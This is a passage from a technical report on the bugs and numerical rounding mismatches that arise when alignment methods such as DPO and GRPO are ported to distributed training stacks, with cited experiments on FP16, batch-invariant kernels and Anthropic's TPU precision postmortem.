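Training can go wrong even when the loss is correct. PyTorch normally records each operation and derives the gradients from that record. The blog post *loss parallel* (2025) describes a version in which each processor masks out the targets it doesn't hold, as step 3 requires. This gives the right loss, but on a processor that doesn't hold the target, the mask also cuts the recorded link between the loss and the logits, so those logits get no gradient. In the example, the log-probability should have gradients of 0.356 and −0.087 for the logits on the first processor and −0.237 and −0.032 for those on the second. With the broken link, the last two would be zero, and training would stop pushing down the competing tokens on the second processor. NVIDIA avoids this by writing the backward pass by hand,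 with a gradient of one minus the token's probability for the target and minus the token's probability for any other token.

Engineers don't have to write all of this from scratch. NVIDIA's *Megatron Core User Guide* lists a ready-made class that computes cross-entropy, the standard loss in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, when the vocabulary is split across processors. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.tensor.parallel.loss* includes a setting that lets the ordinary cross-entropy function work on split logits. Cross-entropy for one token is minus its log-probability, so a stack with either feature already has most of the code DPO needs. The engineer still has to call the stack's function instead of the one in the research script.

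### Averages over microbatches

Suppose a batch consists of two microbatches. One has 10 tokens with a total loss of 20, and the other has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The mean losses per token are 2 and 1, and a program that averages them gets 1.5. The mean over all 100 tokens is 110/100, or 1.1. Averaging the means gives each token in the short microbatch nine times the weight of a token in the long one, so short texts influence training too much.

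Code that averages the loss over a batch can become incorrect when ported to a distributed stack. If the whole batch fits in memory, the code averages over all its tokens. Once the stack splits the batch into successive microbatches or across data-parallel processors, the same code computes a separate mean for each portion. The correct procedure is to count the tokens in all portions first, then divide each portion's summed loss by that total.

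Whether a loss is vulnerable depends on what it averages over:

- Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning usually average over tokens, so the error appears whenever the portions have different numbers of tokens.
- Standard DPO averages its loss over pairs. It is safe if every microbatch has the same number of pairs, however long the answers are.
- The extra term that Meta added to DPO is equally safe if the code averages within each answer first. If it averages over all tokens in the microbatch, the error returns.
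- Reinforcement learning losses come in both forms, so an engineer has to check whether the original code averages over answers or over tokens.

Most users of Hugging Face's Transformers library, one of the most widely used in the field, did not notice this mistake until October 2024. The library lets users split a large batch into microbatches that are processed one after another, a technique called gradient accumulation, which is supposed to give the same result as one large batch. Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the discrepancy in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it.

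The Hans, who develop the fine-tuning software Unsloth, kept the total batch at 16 examples and varied how many microbatches they divided it into. The training loss was higher with more microbatches. When they removed the division by token count, all the loss curves matched, so the main cause was the denominator rather than rounding error, which had been a popular explanation. The distance between the trained weights and those from a single full batch grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of microbatches rose, compared with a distance of 0.0068 that they attributed to rounding alone.

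Their post also offers a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, which isn't generally true. If the 10 tokens in the example above had a total loss of 5 instead of 20, the faulty average would be 0.75 and the correct one 0.95.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the bug to each model's default loss function, which averaged over the tokens in one microbatch and had no information about the others. The fix adds up the losses and divides by the token count for the whole batch. Hugging Face shipped it for the most popular models in less than 24 hours, with the rest to follow, and began work on letting users supply their own loss function. A custom function still has to use the whole-batch token count. Otherwise, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*,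 the software divides the loss by the number of microbatches, which repeats the original mistake.

A popular library contained a bug for three years, which suggests that maintained code is not always safer than a rewrite. Laboratories compare parallelism layouts to catch such bugs. Meta found several numerical problems in Llama 3's training by checking whether the loss stayed the same across layouts.

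### Pipeline stages

A typical research script calls the model, computes the loss from its output and then starts the backward pass. Pipeline parallelism splits the model into stages on different processors, and only the last stage produces logits. The stack schedules each stage's work on each microbatch, so the script can't keep its own training loop. The engineer has to pass the loss to the stack as a function that runs on the last stage. For DPO, both answers in a pair must also reach that stage in the same microbatch, or the code has to store one answer's log-probability until the other arrives.

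A pipeline also limits the choice of batch size, because later stages sit idle while the first microbatch works its way down the line, and early stages sit idle at the end. Meta gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

$$\frac{P - 1}{V \times M}$$

$P$ is the number of stages, $M$ the number of microbatches and $V$ the number of separate groups of layers that each processor holds. The 8,192-processor version of Meta's layout has 16 stages and 64 copies of the model, so Rafailov and colleagues' batch of 64 pairs would give each copy one pair. With $V = 1$, the processors would be idle for 15 times as long as they worked. Using a single copy on 128 processors, with 64 microbatches of one pair each, would reduce idle time to 0.23 times working time. The laboratory could instead raise the batch size and keep more copies, but it would then depart from the published settings and might need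 a new learning rate.

Meta found a related limit in existing pipeline software, which accepted only certain numbers of microbatches, and wrote a more flexible schedule. It also removed one layer each from the first and last stages, because the first used more memory and the last also had to compute the loss. A method that adds work to the loss, as DPO does, could unbalance the stages again.

### Packed sequences

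The simplest way to handle texts of different lengths in a batch is to pad the short ones with dummy tokens. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that in reinforcement learning, the mean length in a batch is often a half to a quarter of the maximum. Padding to the maximum would then waste half to three-quarters of the positions. Large stacks instead pack several texts end to end in one row, as NVIDIA did when it fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

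A script that expects one answer per row can get the answer's log-probability by adding up the token log-probabilities across the whole row. A packed row holds several answers, so the same sum would merge them. Two answers with log-probabilities of −200.2 and −180.9 would become one with −381.1. The engineer has to record where each answer begins and ends and add up each segment separately. The model's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, also needs a mask so that one answer doesn't influence the next. Meta found that such a mask made little difference in standard pretraining but mattered in continued training on very long texts.

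Context parallelism complicates the sum further because it can split one answer across several processors. Meta cut each long text into 32 chunks and gave each of 16 processors one chunk from the first half and one from the second, to even out the work. Processor 0 held the first and last chunks, so an answer at the end of the text could start on one processor and finish on another. The code then has to add the partial sums across processors, as well as handle the split vocabulary.

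### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router chooses which experts process each token. A script written for ordinary models has no code for routing, and a DPO paper with experiments only on ordinary models gives no guidance on it. For instance, training usually includes an extra loss term to spread tokens evenly among the experts, and the engineer has to decide whether to keep that term during DPO.

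Some stacks also drop tokens when too many go to the same expert, so an answer's log-probability can depend on which other answers share its batch. If a laboratory computes the reference log-probabilities in advance, as the Allen Institute for AI does, but groups the answers differently during training, the log-ratios may not start at exactly zero.

The number of tokens per expert changes with every batch, which conflicts with CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that saves time by recording a fixed series of operations and replaying it. In its GB200 tests, NVIDIA recorded the attention and routing steps but not the experts' computation. In methods that generate text during training, the generation and training software may send the same token to different experts. NVIDIA's stack can record the choices made during generation and enforce them in training.

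The reference model also takes more memory than its computation per token suggests. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for any one token, but all of them have to be available. A BF16 copy takes 1,370 GB, which is more than the full DPO setup for a 70-billion-parameter model takes, excluding activations.

### Checkpoint formats

Research code commonly loads a model from a checkpoint, or saved set of weights, in Hugging Face's format. Megatron uses a different format, with its own way of naming and dividing the layers. NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge converts checkpoints in both directions, and several reinforcement learning frameworks use it. For a model with an unusual architecture, someone first has to specify which weights in one format correspond to which in the other.

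DPO requires converting the model's weights only at the start and end of training. In reinforcement learning, the generation software has to load the updated weights after every training step, often in Hugging Face's format, so a slow converter that would be a minor nuisance in DPO would hold up the whole run.

### Code that reads or edits activations

Methods such as activation oracles depend on a model's activations, the internal values it computes, which DPO doesn't need to access. In PyTorch, a researcher can attach a hook, a function that runs whenever a given layer does and can read or change its output. Hooks are convenient on one machine, but several features of a large stack interfere with them.

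Activation oracles for open models read from three layers spread through the model. In a pipeline, those layers belong to different stages, so the stack has to move the activations to wherever the code uses them. The stack may also have already freed them. Meta's pipeline deletes a stage's inputs and outputs once training no longer needs them, and NVIDIA's stack discards some outputs early and recomputes them in the backward pass. A hook on a recomputed layer may run twice, which would duplicate a log entry or consume a second random number. CUDA Graphs replay GPU operations without running the Python code, so an ordinary hook may not run.

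Tensor parallelism can cause the same kind of error as a split vocabulary. The activation oracle formula rescales one vector to the length of another. If a stack split the vector (3, 4) between two processors, one would compute a length of 3 and the other 4, but the true length is 5. Megatron normally keeps vectors whole between layers, where the oracles operate, and splits them inside a layer, so a method that edits activations inside a layer would need to calculate the length across processors. The laboratories haven't described how they port such methods, so this is an inference from how the stacks work. It is one possible reason why Anthropic's oracles for Claude inserted activations at a different place and in a different way from the open version.

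### JAX

A laboratory that trains with JAX can't run a PyTorch script directly, and translating it line by line often fails. Ordinary PyTorch runs each operation when Python reaches it. JAX's compiler first runs the Python function with tracers, stand-ins that have an array's shape and number format but not its values. It records the operations, compiles them and uses the compiled version for later calls. A Python "if" that depends on a traced value therefore produces an error, as JAX's *Tracing* explains. The programmer can declare the value fixed, but JAX then compiles the function again for each new value.

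Other differences produce wrong results without an error. JAX's *The Sharp Bits* gives the example of a compiled function that adds a global variable to its input. If the programmer changes the variable from 0 to 10 after the first call, calling the function with 5 returns 5 instead of 15, because the compiled version still contains the old value. A DPO script that kept $\beta$ in a global variable and changed it halfway through training could go on using the original $\beta$. JAX also gives no error when a script reads past the end of an array. It returns the last item, so a token ID that is too large could yield the log-probability of an unrelated token.

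JAX also requires static shapes: the size of every array in a compiled function must be known in advance. A PyTorch programmer who wanted to leave formatting tokens out of the DPO loss, as Meta did, might select the remaining tokens and add up their log-probabilities. This selection fails in a compiled JAX function because its size depends on the data. The usual solution is to replace the unwanted values with zero and sum the full array. Batches also need to be padded to a limited number of lengths, since each new shape triggers another compilation. PyTorch code often changes part of an array in place, but JAX doesn't allow this, so the code has to create an updated copy.

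Random number generation also needs a different design. JAX's *Pseudorandom numbers* contrasts JAX with NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, which keeps a hidden global state that changes with every call. PyTorch also has a global generator by default. JAX functions take an explicit key and return the same numbers whenever they receive the same key, so the program has to split the key to get new ones. If a port passed the same key at every training step, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, would switch off the same parts each time.

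The mathematics of DPO stays the same in JAX, but the surrounding program has to pass every weight, setting and random key in and out of its functions. These changes may leave little of the original structure, and the result is closer to a reimplementation than a port. Coding agents may reduce the labour, but someone still has to check for silent errors.

### When porting is cheap

Adapters, the small matrices that Li trained while leaving the original weights unchanged, solve much of the memory problem. In the SteerLM experiment, using LoRA, the most common type, meant training only 89 million parameters and reduced the minimum number of processors from 32 to 8. Shen and colleagues report that the LoRA model scored 7.43 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 7.54 for full training, a difference they consider within the benchmark's noise.

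For DPO the memory saving is greater, because the program can switch the adapter off and use the frozen model as the reference. The frozen BF16 weights take 140 GB and the adapter takes about 1.4 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, about 141 GB in total instead of 1,260 GB. Two 80 GB processors could hold that before activations, and one server with eight would have plenty of room, so a research script might run with few changes. Adapters suit experiments and methods that still work with few trainable weights. A laboratory may still prefer full training, as Anthropic did for its activation oracles.

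Modular frameworks also help. Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 B300 processors with a modified version of TorchTitan, a PyTorch framework for large-scale training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a main layout that combined expert parallelism with the kind of data parallelism that the DPO repository recommends. Each processor fetches a layer's full weights before using them, so it has the complete vocabulary and complete activation vectors for its own texts. Much of the code written for a single machine would therefore still work, except for the averaging. The team still had to search nightly builds of a software package for one that worked with its setup.

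Once a framework computes log-probabilities correctly, methods that use the same inputs take little work to add. Shen and colleagues implemented DPO on Megatron and repeated the recipe of Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model. DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 6.77 to 7.60, compared with 6.64 to 7.34 in the original, so the retained effect (the new gain divided by the original gain) was about 1.2. The two gains differ by 0.13 points, about the same as the gap they treated as noise in the SteerLM test, so the result is consistent with the full gain carrying over but doesn't show an improvement on the original. They also report that three variants of DPO needed only "minimal code changes".

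Methods that change only the training data, such as inoculation prompting in supervised fine-tuning, take even less work to move because the stack stays the same. Reinforcement learning takes much more. The version of RLHF in NeMo-Aligner uses four models: the one in training, its reference, a reward model and a critic that predicts future reward. To use fewer processors, the toolkit keeps the reference weights in the host computer's memory and swaps them in when needed. When Shen and colleagues replaced its specialized text generator with the one from the training framework, each step took almost seven times as long. With a 405-billion-parameter model on 1,008 H100s, a step took about 165 seconds, including 140 for generating answers and less than six for training.

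## Experiments on numerical precision and mismatched engines

Two correct programs can train a model differently because they round numbers in different places. An engineer can therefore avoid every bug described so far, including faulty averages over microbatches, and still not match the original training. The rounding differences are harmless in many calculations, but in reinforcement learning on long answers they can ruin a training run.

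### Rounding and the order of addition

In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. The sum 257 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again for the same reason. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258, which BF16 can store exactly.

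FP16 keeps three more binary digits and gives 258 in either order, but the same error occurs at 2,048. In FP32 it occurs at about 16.8 million. Higher precision makes these errors smaller but does not remove them.

Nearly every number in a language model is a sum of many products, and the order of addition depends on the software and the hardware. In bfloat16, a processor that adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right gets 256, because each 1 is lost to rounding. If a second processor holds the two 1s, it adds them first and sends 2 to the first processor, which gets 258. Tensor parallelism splits sums across processors in this way, so the same model can give slightly different outputs on four processors and on eight.

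The order of addition also depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a processor. Different kernels split large sums into different blocks. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* that even a deterministic kernel, which always gives the same output for the same batch, may use different blocks when the batch size changes. The probabilities computed for a text can then depend on how many other texts the processor handles at the same time. A batch-invariant kernel avoids this by fixing the blocks and the order of addition.

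Kernels often keep running totals in FP32 and round only the result to BF16, so real errors are usually smaller than in the example. But a large model has dozens of layers, and each one starts from the rounded output of the one before.

### Training-inference mismatch

The training-inference mismatch for one token is the gap between the log-probabilities that the training software and the inference engine give it under the same weights:

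$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{inf}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. For a whole answer of $T$ tokens the gaps add up, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{inf}}(y \mid x)} = \exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\Big)$$

If the training software consistently gives each token a log-probability 0.001 higher than the engine does, the gap over 10,000 tokens is 10, and the sequence's probability ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the errors are instead independent, each +0.001 or −0.001 with equal chance, they largely cancel. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of tokens, reaching about 0.1, so the ratio stays within about 10% of 1.

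Real errors are partly systematic. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a model in which rounding adds a little random noise to every logit in the engine. If the noise raises the probability of a rare token, the engine picks that token more often. The sampled answers therefore contain too many tokens whose probability the noise raised, and the engine's log-probability for those tokens tends to be higher than the training software's.

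In their derivation, this bias is proportional to the variance of the noise. With errors of about 0.001, it would be around a millionth per token, which hardly matters even over 10,000 tokens. The bias matters in practice because some errors are much larger. Zhong and colleagues found a small average gap when they trained the open model Qwen3-1.7B, but the largest gap in a batch could be close to 1. In another test, they followed Qwen3-8B through the start of a solution, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". In the position of the word "that", the training software's most likely token, at about 56%, was a colon followed by line breaks.

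Li, Xu and colleagues show that if the noise changes each logit by at most $\epsilon$, the gap for a token with probability $p$ is at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$, so the limit is smaller for tokens the model predicts more confidently. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.0198 for one with a probability of 1%.

Ke, Cai and Wang measured the gap in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), using 512 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model. On average, vLLM gave each token it sampled a log-probability 0.00065 higher than Hugging Face's training software did. The answers averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the mean gap per answer was about 3.65, which corresponds to a factor of about 39 in probability. This is much closer to the example of a consistent error than to the one where errors cancel.

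### Why the mismatch biases training

Reinforcement learning updates a model to make well-rewarded answers more likely. The update calculation assumes that the answers were sampled from the same probabilities that the training software computes. When an engine with slightly different probabilities generates the answers, the average update is wrong.

Suppose a model must choose between two answers, A and B, that both earn a reward of 1. The training software gives each a probability of 0.5, but the engine that generates the answers gives A 0.6. Each A in the batch pushes A's logit up by 0.5, and each B pushes it down by 0.5. If half the answers were A, the pushes would cancel, as they should when neither answer is better. With the engine's samples, the average push is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training wrongly favours A.

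Li, Xu and colleagues give the general form of the error:

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{train}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{inf}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right) R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward, and the term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the answer more likely. The error is zero if the two programs agree on every answer.

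GRPO subtracts the average reward of all the answers to a prompt, which would remove the error in the example above but doesn't remove it in general. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) explain in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the expected reward changes over the course of an answer. It is above the prompt's average partway through a good solution and below it after a mistake. Training therefore pulls the model towards the engine's probabilities in some places and pushes it away in others.

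Standard DPO normally avoids the mismatch, but an engineer could reintroduce it by computing the reference log-probabilities with a fast inference engine. With a consistent gap of 0.001 per token, the log-ratio of a 500-token answer would start at 0.5 instead of zero. The loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios of two answers, so most of the error would cancel if the answers were about the same length.

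### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models have a larger mismatch because the router either selects each expert or doesn't. If two experts have almost the same score for a token, a tiny rounding difference can make the engine and the training software select different ones. From that layer on, the two programs use different weights for that token.

*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the logits from the two programs. In a model without experts, the differences stayed close to zero, as expected from BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a few were very large. Large differences were more common when the programs chose different experts at more layers.

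### FP16 training

In October 2025, researchers at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore proposed fixing the mismatch simply by replacing BF16 with the older FP16 format. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that BF16 is the root cause. FP16 has eight times as many steps between neighbouring powers of two, so small differences between two programs are less likely to change the rounded result.

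They first generated answers with vLLM and recomputed the probabilities with DeepSpeed. Over whole answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16. The format made little difference to the model's ability before training. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. Any benefit during training therefore probably came from closer agreement between the programs rather than better initial answers.

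For the training test, Qi and colleagues had the model try each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, 40 times. They kept the 1,460 problems that it solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so that a sound algorithm should eventually reach almost 100%. They ran the test in two open frameworks, VeRL and Oat:

- GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% in VeRL and 84% in Oat, then collapsed.
- GRPO with a correction for each token peaked at 82% and 88% and also collapsed.
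- GRPO with a correction for whole answers remained stable but learned slowly and reached at most 95%.
- Training in FP16 reached 99%, even with a basic algorithm.

The 11-point difference between VeRL and Oat arose with the same model, problems and nominal algorithm. Qi and colleagues attribute such differences to the underlying distributed software, which was DeepSpeed in one case and PyTorch in the other. They also had to fix a bug in VeRL's version of the GRPO variant they used. The difference matters for reimplementation because an engineer who tried the algorithm in only one framework could easily have mistaken a strength or weakness of the software for one of the algorithm.

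In FP16, the algorithms performed almost equally well. Much of the corrected algorithms' advantage in BF16 therefore seems to come from compensating for the mismatch. A laboratory whose two programs already agree closely could reimplement such an algorithm perfectly and gain little from it.

FP16 also helped with Qwen3-14B-Base and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. A more precise format would shrink rounding differences wherever they came from, so these results don't prove that BF16 is the cause. Qi and colleagues also prevented the collapse while still training in BF16, by using FP32 for generation.

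### A reference with no mismatch

In May 2026, Zhong and colleagues removed the mismatch altogether. Their engine, VeXact, uses the same model code as the training software, along with batch-invariant kernels, so the two programs compute exactly the same probabilities. Any difference between a VeXact run and a vLLM run should then be due to the mismatch.

They used 64 H100 processors to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that uses each batch of answers for only one update. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, but then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. This is the clearest evidence that rounding differences alone can cause a collapse.

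A second experiment concerned a detail that someone reimplementing GRPO has to settle. GRPO often uses one batch of answers for several updates, and it compares each token's current probability with its old one, from when the engine wrote the answer. The programmer can recompute the old probability in the training software or record the engine's own value. Both are reasonable readings of the formula, but with Qwen3-1.7B and vLLM they failed in different ways:

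| Old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Recomputed in the training software | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| Recorded from vLLM | Fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero |
| VeXact, where the two are identical | Stayed around 0.93 |

Recording the engine's values doesn't solve the problem because the training software still computes the update. In the first ten steps of another run with recorded values, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction given their reward, compared with none with VeXact.

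Monitoring how far the model has moved from its old version can also fail to reveal a problem. Many teams track this measure, assuming that a sudden jump precedes trouble. When Zhong and colleagues recomputed the old probabilities, it stayed close to the VeXact values for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. A laboratory that checked its own version of GRPO this way could miss the fault.

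### Where the rounding happens

Matching every operation may be unnecessary. In October 2026, Ke and colleagues first varied only the compiler setting, switching it on or off separately in vLLM and in the training software. Training in BF16 was stable when both programs used the compiler and when neither did. When only one used it, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

A compiler can fuse several operations into one kernel and keep the intermediate results in FP32. Separate kernels store those results in BF16 between operations. If one operation produces 257 and the next subtracts 256, the fused kernel returns 1, but the separate kernels round 257 to 256 and return 0. Both versions take BF16 inputs and return BF16 outputs, so a configuration file that lists only the format would not distinguish them.

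Ke and colleagues found that fusion moved the rounding in three parts of Qwen models: rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes the position of each token; an activation function called SwiGLU; and a normalization step. They made the training software keep FP32 values in the same places as vLLM and changed nothing else. All four models they tested collapsed without this change and trained stably with it. Changing only the RoPE calculation was enough to prevent the collapse.

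The change in average mismatch hardly explains why training became stable. The RoPE change reduced the average by 22.1% in one model, 8.9% in another and only 3.4% in Qwen3-1.7B, yet training became stable each time. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places may do more damage than errors in others, but they haven't shown why.

More precision sometimes made the mismatch worse. Using FP32 only for the SwiGLU step raised the average gap for Qwen3-8B-Base from about 0.00038 to 0.00042. An engineer who improves the arithmetic in one part of a port can therefore increase its mismatch with the engine. The compiler test gave a similar result. With the training software's compiler off, switching off vLLM's compiler as well restored stability, although it made some of vLLM's intermediate results less precise.

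### Rounding errors and outdated weights

Large systems often let the engine keep writing answers with old weights while training continues, which saves time but adds another source of mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two sources by running the training software once more with the engine's old weights:

$$\delta_t = \underbrace{\log \pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}} - \log \pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}_{\text{outdated weights}} + \underbrace{\log \pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}} - \log \pi_{\text{inf}}^{\text{old}}}_{\text{numerical gap}}$$

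The experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle. When the engine used FP8, an eight-bit format, the numerical gap stayed at about 0.02 per token. When the engine kept its initial weights, the part of the gap due to outdated weights grew by a factor of about 100. This growth can reinforce itself, because a biased update moves the model further from the engine's weights and makes the next update more biased.

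The remedy depends on the source of the mismatch. The table gives test accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 8.2% of the puzzles before training and 46.5% after training with a BF16 engine and current weights. Importance weights adjust how much each token counts. Score centering subtracts the average push that the engine's samples would produce if every answer had the same reward. That average push is 0.1 in the example with answers A and B. PPO, an older algorithm, limits how far each update can move the model.

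| Method | FP8 engine | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance weights and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

These are short runs on a very small model, with 64 test puzzles, so differences of a point or two mean little. The PPO result disagrees with that of Marek and Ryabinin, who introduced score centering and had found that PPO could train with outdated weights. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the disagreement to an implementation choice. Their PPO limits each update relative to the model just before the batch, so it ignores how far the model has already moved since the engine last received new weights.

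They then limited updates relative to the engine's weights, as part of a new method that also uses score centering and refreshes the engine when necessary. With old weights at the start, the trained model deviated from ordinary training by 1.9 times the noise floor, compared with 699 times for their PPO. The new method changes several things at once, so this doesn't cleanly test the explanation, but it does suggest that two programs can both implement PPO and behave very differently.

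### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | How much each sampled token or answer counts | An extra pass through the model, unless the stack already computes the probabilities |
| FP16 in both programs | The number format | No loss of speed in small tests, but a narrower range and checks for overflow |
| FP32 for generation only | The engine's number format | Generation almost three times slower |
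| FP32 in selected places | Where the training software rounds | 0.9% to 2.0% more training computation for RoPE alone, 5.3% to 10.9% for all three places |
| Batch-invariant kernels and shared model code | The order of addition and the code itself | Slower generation, without an agreed figure |
| Routing replay | Which experts the training software uses | The engine must record its choices and send them to the training software |

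Importance weighting multiplies each sample by the probability the training software gives it, divided by the probability the engine gives it. In the example with two answers, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 and B gets 0.5/0.4, which removes the false preference for A. The weights require an additional pass to compute probabilities. Qi and colleagues estimate the overhead at about 25%, assuming that computing gradients takes twice as long as computing probabilities. On that assumption, the additional pass takes up a quarter of the new total time and makes the total a third longer than before. Training with the weights still optimizes the model for the training software's probabilities, but users get answers from the engine, a mismatch that Qi and colleagues call a deployment gap.

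A few very large weights can dominate an update, so most methods cap or discard them. Yu and colleagues show that the weight for a token is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is its probability in the training software and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the weight is 2.55 for a token with $p = 0.1$ but only 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$. A fixed cap of 2 would therefore cut the weight of the uncertain token and leave the confident one alone, although the underlying disagreement is the same. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap that is tighter for confident tokens, $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, apart from a small adjustment for tokens with $p$ close to 1.

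They tested ten approaches on three mixture-of-experts models, with three seeds each. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 31.0% without correction, 32.5% with uncapped weights, 31.4% with a fixed cap and 34.8% with their own cap. FP16 also gave 31.0%. On the other two models, its accuracy was less than 0.3 points higher than without correction, which is within the variation between seeds.

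Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains from FP16, including on a base version of one of the same models. Yu and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and their uncorrected models finished slightly better than they started, so FP16 had no collapse to prevent. FP16 may help mainly when a run would otherwise fail, which would explain the different results.

The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range. A gradient of 0.00000001, for example, becomes zero. The standard solution is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number. All processors have to use the same multiplier and check for overflow at each step. Qi and colleagues note that very large models might overflow more often. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters.

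Researchers agree less about whether exact matching is practical. Li, Xu and colleagues claim that making the two programs match bit for bit would "catastrophically reduce throughput". Zhong and colleagues say that VeXact is fast enough for practical training, and they cite faster batch-invariant kernels from DeepSeek and others. Neither group reports a figure that would resolve the disagreement. Zhong and colleagues also found that a well-chosen combination of capped weights and discarded answers came close to VeXact's results, although they needed VeXact to tell which combination worked.

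Routing replay, which NVIDIA's stack supports, removes only the differences in expert choice, so rounding differences inside the experts remain. The recorded choices can also take up a lot of space. For a model with 48 expert layers and eight experts per token, there are 384 choices to record per token, or about 7.7 million for a 20,000-token answer.

The studies also disagree about the root cause. Qi and colleagues blame BF16, Ke and colleagues emphasize that the two programs round in different places, and Yu and colleagues emphasize routing in mixture-of-experts models. These explanations are partly compatible, since a coarse format makes every other difference larger. But BF16 can't be a sufficient cause, because Ke and colleagues trained stably in BF16 once the two programs rounded in similar places.

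### BF16 and FP32 on Anthropic's TPUs

Frontier laboratories have said little about training-inference mismatch in their own training. The closest public case is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), which shows that precision differences can cause problems in a frontier laboratory's own software. The postmortem concerns the serving software that generates answers for users, not an alignment method or a training run.

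Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Nvidia and on Google's TPUs. In December 2024, its engineers discovered that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token, even at a setting that should always choose it. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Because of this mismatch, operations sometimes ranked different tokens highest, and the most probable token could disappear from the list of candidates.

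Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4004. FP32 preserves the difference, but BF16 rounds both to about 0.4004. An operation in BF16 may therefore choose either token, while one in FP32 always chooses the first. These numbers are illustrative because Anthropic doesn't publish the values involved.

The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they deployed code that fixed the precision problem, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. Removing it exposed a separate bug in an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 3.

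The bug was hard to reproduce because it could depend on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations did not show the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The engineers eventually switched to an exact method and moved more operations to FP32, which Anthropic says reduced efficiency only slightly. A similar fault in a reimplemented training method could go unnoticed if the laboratory checked only benchmark scores.

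### Mathematics scores and safety behaviour

Nearly all the training experiments above reward correct answers to mathematics problems or number puzzles. A program can check those answers, and the solutions often run to thousands of tokens, so small errors can build up. Alignment training may use shorter answers and a learned reward model, so the same mismatch could do less damage. The damage could also be harder to see, because a model's refusals or honesty might change while its average reward stays the same.

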